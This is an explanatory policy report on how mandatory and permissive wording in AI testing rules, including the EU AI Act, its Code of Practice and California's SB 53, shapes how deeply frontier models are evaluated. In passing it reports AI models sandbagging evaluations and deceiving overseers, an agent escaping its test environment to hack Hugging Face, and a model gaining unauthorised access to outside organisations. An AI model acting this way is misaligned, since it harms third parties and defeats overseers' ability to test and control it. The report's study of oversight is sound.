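# "May" and "Shall" in AI Evaluation Rules: How Wording Affects What Gets Tested

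## What do "may" and "shall" mean in a rule about testing?

AI developers test frontier models, the most capable of their day, for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and they sometimes let outside organisations do the same. Laws, voluntary codes and company policies now govern part of this work. Their mandatory clauses, usually worded with "shall" or "must", impose a duty to test, while their permissive clauses, usually worded with "may", give someone the power to test but no duty to use it. Nobody appears to have directly compared the two wordings on frontier models, so evidence about which one leads to deeper testing has to come from law, other industries and what is known about AI testing in general.

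A rule could say "the evaluator may test for deception" or "the evaluator shall test for deception". Deception here means a model misleading the people it works for, for instance by reporting an unfinished task as finished. Under "may", the evaluator has the authority to run this test, and the developer cannot object that deception was outside the agreed scope, but the evaluator can also choose not to test for it. Under "shall", an evaluator that never tests for deception breaks the rule.

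The "shall" version requires less than it seems to, though. An evaluator could ask the model one question, record an honest answer and arguably have complied. Neither version specifies how long the evaluator must spend or what happens if the model behaves oddly partway through. They also place no duty on the developer, who could hand over the model two days before release.

### The vocabulary of AI testing

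A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions that a program marks. In others, the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, and testers examine the record of what it did. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from risk assessment, which people often confuse with it. Risk assessment identifies possible harms in advance, along with their severity and likelihood. Evaluation checks empirically whether a failure occurs, how often, and under which conditions.

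A poor score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability during a test with better prompts, tools, or fine-tuning (further training, for example on the task in question). Much of this work is fixing mundane problems. El Filali and Bedar note that a model trained on one prompt format may fail dramatically when the tester uses another. They also describe agent tasks that omit a file path the grader later assumes, so the score measures guesswork. A tester who stops at the first failure in such a case will report a model as less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

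An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests the developer's models. They depend on what the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says this is typically limited access to the model, limited technical information and limited time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) adds that most external evaluators had not had access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it difficult to judge a company's internal safeguards.

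A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for and manage severe risks from its most capable models. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing the tests and their results. Roughly, the system card is the evidence that the developer kept the promises in its framework.

### Must, should and may

Drafters of technical standards often define their verbs in advance, usually with three levels of obligation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of US listed companies, does this in *Rule 3101. Certain Terms Used in Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards*. In the version effective from 31 December 2016, "must", "shall" and "is required" mark unconditional responsibilities, which the auditor has to fulfil "in all cases in which the circumstances exist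 to which the requirement applies". "Should" marks a presumptively mandatory responsibility. The auditor has to comply, or else demonstrate and document that an alternative was sufficient to achieve the standard's objectives. "May", "might" and "could" mark a responsibility to consider. These matters "require the auditor's attention and understanding", and the auditor uses professional judgement to decide whether to do anything further. Where a standard uses "should consider", the auditor is presumptively required to consider the action but not to carry it out.

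Goelzer (2004), a Board member, told the Board in *Statement Regarding Imperatives in Board Standards* that the rule was mostly a written version of how sophisticated accountants already read their standards, and that its only real novelty was the duty to document departures from a "should". That duty would be useful in AI testing too. An evaluator told that it "should" test for deception could still decline, but it would have to record a reason that someone else could check.

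Internet standards use nearly the same words, but their weakest level is weaker. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines MUST, REQUIRED and SHALL as "an absolute requirement of the specification". SHOULD means that an implementer may ignore an item for valid reasons, after understanding and weighing the full implications. MAY means that an item is "truly optional", so one vendor can include it while another leaves it out. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) later clarified that only the capitalised words have these meanings.

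The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define these words in a third way. In Part 2 of their Directives, ISO/IEC (2021) reserve "shall" for requirements, which they define as "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled". Anyone who claims conformance cannot deviate from them. "Should" marks a recommendation, a particularly suitable course of action that does not exclude others. "May" conveys "consent or liberty (or opportunity) to do something". ISO and IEC do not let drafters use "must" in place of "shall", because they keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature. They also advise against "may not", which a reader can take as either a prohibition or permission not to act.

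So the conventions mostly agree on what "shall" means but disagree on "may". Suppose a rule says an evaluator "may" test for deception, and the evaluator never considers doing so. The evaluator has failed in a responsibility if "may" has the PCAOB's meaning, but has done nothing wrong if it has Bradner's or that of ISO and IEC. If a rule on AI testing doesn't define "may", it is unclear which of these applies.

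Both the PCAOB and Bradner were wary of the strongest terms. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed the PCAOB's proposal in 2004, it recorded one commenter's fear that mandated procedures, in the wrong circumstances, "may provoke unthinking performance on the part of auditors", and replied that the PCAOB expected to use unconditional duties sparingly. Bradner wanted imperatives only where systems need them to work together or to limit harmful behaviour, and not as a way to impose one method on everybody. These are the expectations of experienced drafters rather than measurements, and the worry is specifically about duties that prescribe a procedure.

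### The task and the person it falls on

The verb is one of three choices a drafter makes, and another is how specific the task is. The clause about deception is partly specific, since it names a risk but leaves the test open. A more specific clause could also name the test, the number of runs and the pass mark, while a less specific one could name no risk at all. An enumerated test is a test, or a risk to be tested for, that the rule names. In open-ended testing, evaluators choose what to look for and how, and follow up on what they find. A drafter can choose the verb and the specificity independently, as four invented clauses show.

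| | Named test | Open aim |
|---|---|---|
| **May** | "The evaluator may run the standard deception benchmark." Skipping it breaks nothing. | "The evaluator may investigate any severe risk it considers relevant." The evaluator has full freedom and no minimum to meet. |
| **Shall** | "The evaluator shall run the standard deception benchmark before release." The evaluator has a list to complete. | "The evaluator shall carry out open-ended testing for severe risks before release." The evaluator has to investigate, and chooses where and how. |

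A rule that says an evaluator "shall carry out open-ended testing" requires the work without specifying in advance what the evaluator should look for. Debates about mandatory testing tend to consider only the other diagonal of this table, where required testing follows a checklist and open-ended testing is optional.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is a real clause of this kind. It applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) and requires them to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar note that the Act offers little guidance on what that should involve. They think the vagueness is deliberate, because testing methods change quickly and a detailed rule would soon be obsolete. The drawback is that providers end up defining the tests for their own models.

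The ISO/IEC Directives illustrate the same trade-off with a table. ISO and IEC prefer to require that the table withstand certain stability and strength tests, rather than that it have four wooden legs, because this leaves designers free. But they warn that performance requirements can make testing complicated, costly and lengthy. They also insist that every requirement be verifiable, which rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong". AI rules are not always verifiable. *Expanding External Access* observes that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without clarifying what that means in practice.

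Separating a rule's verb from its specificity also clarifies the policy argument. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Required Evaluations* (2024) reviews public comments and favours requiring independent evaluations "where warranted", as a check on false claims and risky AI. It acknowledges two main objections, that standards for such evaluations are scarce and that the evaluations are expensive, especially for small firms (one business group put an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars). The scarcity of standards is a good reason not to write a particular test into a rule, but a much weaker reason not to require testing at all, because an evaluator with an open-ended duty can change methods as the field improves. The cost objection applies to any duty to test, whether or not the rule names a test.

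The drafter also chooses whom the clause addresses: the developer, an external evaluator or a regulator. "The developer shall test" puts the duty on a company with a commercial interest in the result. "The evaluator may test" has little effect if the developer can refuse access. Bradner dealt with a similar problem by attaching a duty to the other side of an option: a system that leaves out an optional feature MUST still be prepared to work with one that includes it. The equivalent here would be "the evaluator may test for any severe risk, and the developer shall provide the access it requests". Although this wording only permits the evaluator to test, it probably leads to better testing than "the evaluator shall test for deception" does when the evaluator has only two days and a chat interface.

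A qualifier can also make part of a commitment optional, even when the verb is strong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating of company policies, quotes one developer's promise that it "will assess" a model that reaches an alert threshold, "involving internal and external experts as needed". This commits the developer to the assessment but lets it decide whether any outsider takes part. (The same framework scored 10% on having third parties vet its testing protocols, because it never mentions such vetting.) According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, many developers say in their frameworks that they use third-party evaluations "where appropriate", which has the same effect as "may".

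### When courts read the verb differently

Courts sometimes find a duty in permissive words. The classic English authority on when they do so is the House of Lords' decision in *Julius v. Lord Bishop of Oxford* (1880). A parishioner, Dr Julius, complained that his rector used unauthorised ritual and vestments, and asked the bishop to open an inquiry. Under the Church Discipline Act 1840, "it shall be lawful" for a bishop to issue a commission of inquiry on the application of any complainant. The bishop declined. The Court of Queen's Bench ordered him to act, but the Court of Appeal reversed the order, and the Lords agreed that the phrase gave him only a power. Classifying every clause that contains "shall" as a duty would therefore misclassify this one.

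Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, accepted that a power can come with a duty to use it, depending on the nature of the thing to be done, its object, the conditions attached and the people who stand to benefit. He put the burden of showing a duty on whoever alleges one. In the older cases where courts had compelled officials to act, specific people had been owed something: the creditors of a bankrupt banker, constables out of pocket on parish business, a plaintiff entitled to costs. Lord Blackburn accordingly said that enabling words become compulsory "whenever the object of the power is to effectuate a legal right". Public benefit alone was not enough, and Lord Penzance remarked that every power in a general public Act can be assumed to be for the public benefit.

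On this reasoning, a law under which a regulator "may test frontier models for deception" looks much like the bishop's power. The test benefits the public and no particular person has a right to it, so a court probably wouldn't order the regulator to carry it out. That could change if the law let, say, a hospital that had bought a model apply for a test on stated conditions. Lord Blackburn thought the bishop might have been bound to hear and consider the complaint, which the bishop had done. That duty is close to the PCAOB's reading of "may". Evidence of a fault can also turn a power into a duty, as the EU's Court of Justice held for inspectors of medical devices in its 2017 Schmitt judgment.

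Even a "shall" can be unenforceable if it is vague enough. The statute in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, a 2004 U.S. Supreme Court case, provided that the Secretary of the Interior "shall continue to manage" certain lands so as not to impair their suitability as wilderness. An environmental group sued because the responsible agency was letting off-road vehicles damage the land. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous court, held that judges can compel an agency only where it "failed to take a discrete agency action that it is required to take". The statute was "mandatory as to the object to be achieved" but left the agency wide discretion over how to achieve it. A general order to comply would have drawn judges into the daily management of the land.

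The group had also relied on the agency's land use plan, which said one area "will be monitored and closed if warranted". The U.S. Supreme Court treated this as a statement of priorities, not a promise that a court could enforce. It predicted that enforcing such statements would lead the agency to write much vaguer plans. It expressly left open whether a court could enforce a duty to monitor set out in a regulation.

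Some duties fall between the vague and the precise. The court explained that when a law sets a deadline but leaves the manner of acting open, a judge can order the agency to act but cannot dictate what it does. If a statute said that a regulator "shall ensure adequate evaluation of frontier models", a lawsuit to enforce it would probably fail. If it said the regulator "shall test each frontier model for deception within 60 days of release", a judge could order a missing test but could not require it to be thorough.

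Both judgments are about public officials, and *Norton* depends on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs suits against US federal agencies. They are a fair guide to clauses addressed to a regulator, but they do not settle what a regulator can demand of a company or what an evaluator can demand under a contract.

### Coverage and depth

Coverage and depth of testing are separate measures. Coverage is how many of the relevant risks are tested at all. Depth is how hard testers probe a given risk, judged by their effort, access, elicitation and follow-up.

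Coverage is the easier of the two to observe. A reader can start with a list of risks and count how many have a test reported in the developer's system card. The result depends on the list. A developer that names three risks in its own framework and tests all three has complete coverage of that framework, but may have poor coverage of a list drawn up by someone else. The count may also miss tests that the developer ran but did not report.

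Evidence of depth is more scattered. Effort can be measured in person-days and computing spent on one risk. For elicitation, a reader can check how many prompting methods and tools the testers tried before they concluded that the model could not do something, and whether they fine-tuned it. Follow-up is visible where a strange result led to an unplanned test. Access is perhaps the most promising to put on a scale. *Expanding External Access* argues that fuller access lets evaluators assess systems in more breadth and depth, and it proposes a set of access levels that a reader could use as a rough proxy for depth. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a similar case for placing evaluators inside a developer's own systems.

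Much of this information never reaches the public in comparable form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the protocols for external evaluations, their scope or how to disclose the results, and treats the depth of access as a central difficulty. The number of problems testers found cannot replace this information, since a test that finds nothing may mean that the model is safe or that the test was shallow.

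With a fixed budget, testing for more risks leaves less time for each. Suppose a developer spends 60 person-days testing for four risks, an average of 15 days each, and a new rule requires it to test for twelve. The average falls to 5 days per risk if the budget stays the same, but remains 15 if the rule leads the developer to increase the budget to 180 person-days. Time is only one factor in the depth of testing, however, and five days with permission to fine-tune the model may test it more thoroughly than fifteen days in a chat window.

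## How are today's AI testing laws worded, and have their powers been used?

The EU's AI Act uses both words. Under Article 55(1)(a), providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk "shall" evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Under Article 92, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, "may" run its own evaluations. The providers' duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it or use its Article 92 power until 2 August 2026.

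Neither article names a test. Article 55 refers to systemic risks without listing particular ones, and the Act defines the term broadly enough to cover public health, public security, fundamental rights and harm to society as a whole. This largely leaves the choice of tests to the developer, whereas China's testing standard prescribes banks of test questions.

The AI Office can use Article 92 to check whether a provider is complying, if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also use it to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. It doesn't have to run an evaluation in either situation. (Annex VII of the same Act is stricter with the private bodies that certify some high-risk AI systems, which have to run their own tests if the provider's do not satisfy them.)

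### What the Code of Practice adds

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) fills in much of what Article 55 leaves open. Signing the Code is voluntary, but its measures use the mandatory wording "Signatories will", so a company that signs promises to do what they describe, subject to some exemptions.

The promise matters legally because signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55. Companies that don't sign are still bound by Article 55 and must show compliance another way. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that skips a measure has not automatically broken the law, but it has weakened its easiest way of showing that it complied. Most of the relevant companies have signed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually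 Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

The Code names four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

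Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones, which are the minimum they have to cover. They start from five broad types of risk, such as risks to public safety or fundamental rights, and consider incidents, near misses and what they know about similar models.

Deception, the example from the previous section, is not one of the four. The Code mentions it as one way humans could lose control of a model and as a technique for manipulating people. A signatory that tested thoroughly for loss of control would almost certainly test for deception, but one that tested only whether its model could copy itself to another computer could at least argue that it had tested for loss of control.

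A signatory "will" conduct evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" for each risk it identifies. The Code gives examples of methods, including question sets, red-teaming (where testers act as attackers) and studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task, but it doesn't require any particular one. It does require open-ended testing, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

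This is a mandatory clause with an open aim. Its main weakness is that it sets no minimum amount of open-ended testing. If a company let two employees probe a model for an afternoon, the AI Office would have to argue that this was not state of the art. The Code defines that term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. That standard is demanding but hard to verify, and ISO and IEC would probably reject it for the same reason they reject "sufficiently strong". A recital also allows less advanced methods where they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk.

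Appendix 3 of the Code is more concrete about depth and requires evaluations to have internal validity (accurate results within the test), external validity (results that are a good guide to behaviour outside it) and reproducibility. The glossary suggests ways a company might demonstrate these, such as using large enough samples, re-running tests under different conditions, inspecting records of what the model did, and documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

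The rules on elicitation come closer to setting a minimum. Signatories have to reduce the risk that testers fail to bring out an ability or that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They have to at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the tools the model is likely to have in normal use. If a company's risk scenario involves criminals who can fine-tune a model, testing it with plain prompts is not enough. However, the company writes the scenario, so it has some influence over how much elicitation it has to do.

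The Code also calls for testers to have "adequate" access, computing, staff and engineering support, and enough time to do the work competently, with 20 business days as an example. Adequate access can include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. These provisions cover most of what determines how deeply a model is tested, but nearly all of them depend on words like "adequate" and "appropriate".

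The AI Office can check how companies interpret such words. Before release, a signatory sends it a Model Report with all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and a description of how the testers elicited the model's abilities and what access and resources they had. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. This is much of the evidence an outsider would need to judge the depth of the testing, but it goes to the regulator and not necessarily to the public.

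### External evaluators under the Code

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to ensure that qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the signatories' internal tests. The evaluators must have adequate access, information and time. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of these external tests without the evaluators' express permission.

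Under a separate measure for the period after release, signatories will give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions, along with any available chains of thought. They will not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately accessing confidential user data. They also cannot normally delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days.

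This is close to the previous section's suggestion of pairing optional testing with a duty to provide access. But the company still publishes the selection criteria and decides how many evaluators are "adequate", so it could satisfy the wording with a small, unthreatening group.

### Where the Code allows less testing

Throughout a model's life, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points, such as after a certain amount of training. These can be automated and do not have to meet the standards of Appendix 3. Signatories must still complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, but they can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

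The lighter checks matter most for models that a company is still developing or using only internally. Because the full assessment is due "at least before placing the model on the market", a company could apparently run a powerful model on its own systems for months with only lighter checks. The Code requires deeper or broader assessment when the results of those checks, or serious incidents, give reason for it, but a shallow test is less likely to reveal a reason for a deeper one.

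Another exemption removes the duty to use external evaluators, before and after release, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a given risk. The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
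- There are no known differences between the models, and no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

A new flagship model should rarely qualify for the exemption, because it will normally score higher than its predecessor on benchmarks. The exemption looks more useful for smaller or updated versions of a company's existing models, where it probably saves evaluators from repeating work for little benefit. But benchmarks are a poor way to detect some changes. For example, a model could become more likely to deceive people without scoring any higher on a test of its abilities. The third condition is supposed to catch this, but it refers to "known" differences, and a company that hasn't looked for a change in behaviour may not know about it.

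The Code also gives companies a fairly wide choice of reference model. They can use a model that has been through the full assessment. They can also use one that was on the market before the Code was published, provided they have sufficient visibility into it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. So outsiders might never test either the exempted model or its reference model under the Code. The company has to justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report, which gives the AI Office a chance to object.

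A signatory can also go without external evaluators before release if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint any who were adequately qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. That could in principle stop a release, but the exemption itself doesn't require any delay.

This seems meant for a real shortage, since few organisations can test frontier models well. The wording doesn't distinguish between a company that finds no qualified evaluators and one that finds some but offers terms they all refuse. However, a company that offered inadequate access would struggle to argue that it had searched in good faith. The AI Office has held a workshop on these evaluators' qualifications and independence, which are the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified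 independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Clearer criteria would make it easier to check a company's claim that nobody suitable was available.

### What the Commission can demand for its own tests

Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It also lets the Commission request access to the model through an API (an interface through which software communicates with the model) or by other means, including source code. The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's online guide, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

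The regulation lets the Commission choose whether to test, but puts firm duties on the provider once the Commission has requested access. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour), its hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It can ask for every level of access the provider's own employees have. The provider "shall" supply what the Commission requests without undue delay, and "shall" ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

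On paper, this is much better access than external evaluators usually get. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, Uuk (2026) welcomed the equivalent provisions in the March 2026 draft. He cited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, had acknowledged that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had only limited access to information important for interpreting the results.

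Uuk criticized the draft for leaving the length of an evaluation entirely to the Commission's discretion. He wanted the length to reflect the model's complexity and risk, with more time for models that pose systemic risk or when the appointed experts ask for it. Under his proposal, the Commission could also extend an evaluation at any stage. He argued that external evaluators broadly agree that thoroughness depends heavily on how long they have access.

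The adopted regulation still doesn't set a length for evaluators' access. The Commission's decision has to specify a time limit, but this is the provider's deadline for granting access, not the period for which evaluators can use it. The regulation doesn't set a maximum either, so the Commission could plan for several months of testing. A minimum would mainly protect evaluators from pressure inside the Commission to finish quickly, either for political reasons or because staff have other work.

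The Future of Life Institute also recommended access to versions of a model with and without its safety restrictions. The regulation doesn't explicitly mention either version, but it requires access to all elements of the model necessary for the evaluation, which an evaluator could reasonably read as covering both. The Commission made at least one change in the direction Uuk wanted. Its appointed experts now have to declare their interests, a requirement he had found missing from the draft. The Commission did not adopt his proposal to require it to publish a summary of each evaluation's findings.

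### How the Commission has used its powers

For the first year of the providers' duty, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it talked with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that these dialogues remain "a first tool of choice" after August 2026, and that the AI Office "may" use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. Those powers include fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and requesting that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

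IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI voluntarily offered access before the Commission's powers applied, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for its Claude Mythos model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that from August the Commission would ensure it received access to Mythos "if needed". The prospect of these powers may already have encouraged cooperation, but OpenAI had other reasons to want good relations with European governments, so this case doesn't show how much the prospect mattered.

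The AI Office has few people to evaluate models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure of 40 for staff working on AI safety. Testing one frontier model in depth could occupy a good part of such a team, although the Commission can also bring in outside experts.

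On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found the AI Office's approach before August very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

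Requests for information let the AI Office check a company's records more than its model. The Office can learn that a company ran no test for a named risk, or gave its testers only three days. It is much less likely to learn that a test missed something, because it sees only what the company found and chose to record.

Incidents over the summer gave the AI Office stronger reasons to evaluate models itself. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Regnier said that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall models. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considered it new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall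 to specific incidents.

In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said publicly that the requests addressed security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. If the companies' formal answers are also insufficient, that would satisfy one of the conditions for an evaluation under Article 92.

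However, the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers mentioned in Constantin's article argue that this exemption covers incidents during testing. The Commission's investigations suggest that it disagrees, or at least wants to find out whether they are right. If they are, the AI Office would have the least authority during the period when developers first discover what a new model can do. The Code commits signatories to managing risks during development, but because it is voluntary, it cannot extend the Act's scope.

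By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories were concerned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU has too little capacity to verify.

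The Commission doesn't appear to have opened a model evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026, though it might have done so unannounced, since the implementing regulation doesn't require it to tell the public. But the letter evidently treated evaluations as still to come, and the AI Office was still working out how to run one kind. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company over an extended period. Its questions included how long such evaluations should last, how evaluators could expand their scope partway through, and on what grounds a company could redact the results.

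Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will leave its power unused. Asking questions first also fits the wording of Article 92, which treats evaluation partly as a remedy for insufficient information. But the case does show a drawback of permissive clauses. After two serious incidents, the Commission had the authority to demand very deep access but was still sending questions. A duty to evaluate any model involved in a serious incident would have forced it to start sooner, though with around 36 staff and methods still under discussion, it might have produced a hurried evaluation.

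### Testing duties outside the EU

Few countries have gone as far as the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, national strategies and proposals in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Sixteen of them had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

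Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Governments had more often set up bodies to observe and test models, but almost all of these bodies lacked the power to act on what they found, such as by making a developer fix a problem. Their powers were therefore weaker than those the AI Office has under Article 92.

The survey measures what rules contain, not how much testing results from them. A country without a testing duty may still benefit from tests that a company runs to comply with EU law. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how far EU rules will influence practice elsewhere. One side points out that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the fuller documentation only to European customers. The other argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so maintaining a different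 version for each market would be expensive. The second argument seems stronger for testing, because a company that finds a dangerous ability in its model knows about it in every country, though regulators outside the EU may not see the results.

The survey leaves out the United States and China, which host most of the frontier developers. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its testing provisions apply only to those with annual revenues above $500 million. As enacted in 2025, it requires these larger developers to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework has to describe how the developer assesses whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses third parties in those assessments. When the developer releases a new model, it also has to publish a summary of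 its assessments, their results and how much external evaluators took part.

SB 53 therefore uses "shall" mainly to require developers to describe their testing and then follow that description. The law doesn't name a test, require open-ended testing, or set a standard like the Code's "state-of-the-art". New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

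A duty to follow one's own framework can still be strict. A Californian developer that promises external evaluators a month to test each model for deception risks a civil penalty if it gives them a week. This gives companies a reason to prefer vague promises such as "as needed", much as the U.S. Supreme Court predicted of agencies in *Norton*. Customers, researchers and the press can criticize the published framework, which gives companies some reason to be specific, but the law lets each company decide how much testing to promise.

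## What do AI companies commit themselves to test, and what do they report testing?

SB 53 and the Code of Practice both rely on frontier safety frameworks, so AI companies have written much of the wording that governs tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish one. Frameworks typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company should take stronger precautions. Companies test a model to find out how close it is to these thresholds.

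The frameworks of the three leading developers differ in age. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July, as current. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August, but the company doesn't appear to have published it by early December.

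### What the current wording requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines firm and permissive wording. Anthropic "will" publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the dangers of its models as a group. The report has to cover at least four dangers: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI that sabotages important work, and AI that automates research. For each model, Anthropic will document evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". It therefore has to report on testing, but it decides which tests to run and whether outsiders run any of them.

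The policy names no test, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Cyberattacks are not among the four dangers, but Anthropic has to assess them anyway because it signed the Code of Practice. The policy leaves legal requirements that go beyond its own to separate documents.

Anthropic also promises some external review of its Risk Reports, in which reviewers judge the evidence Anthropic has gathered but do not test the model. Review is compulsory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, requests it. It is also compulsory if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that an outsider could not assess its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automated research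 has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic could avoid the second kind of compulsory review by redacting less, which would also help outsiders assess the report.

That second situation may already have arisen. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times story, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. At the time, critics were accusing the company of racing towards AI that can build itself. If that part is the threshold for automated research, a heavily redacted report on those models now needs an outside reviewer.

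OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's rating of company policies, quotes its main clauses. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publish the scope of its testing and its capability evaluations for each category. It commits to having third parties evaluate its safeguards only if it deems this necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available". Its leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI can also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase.

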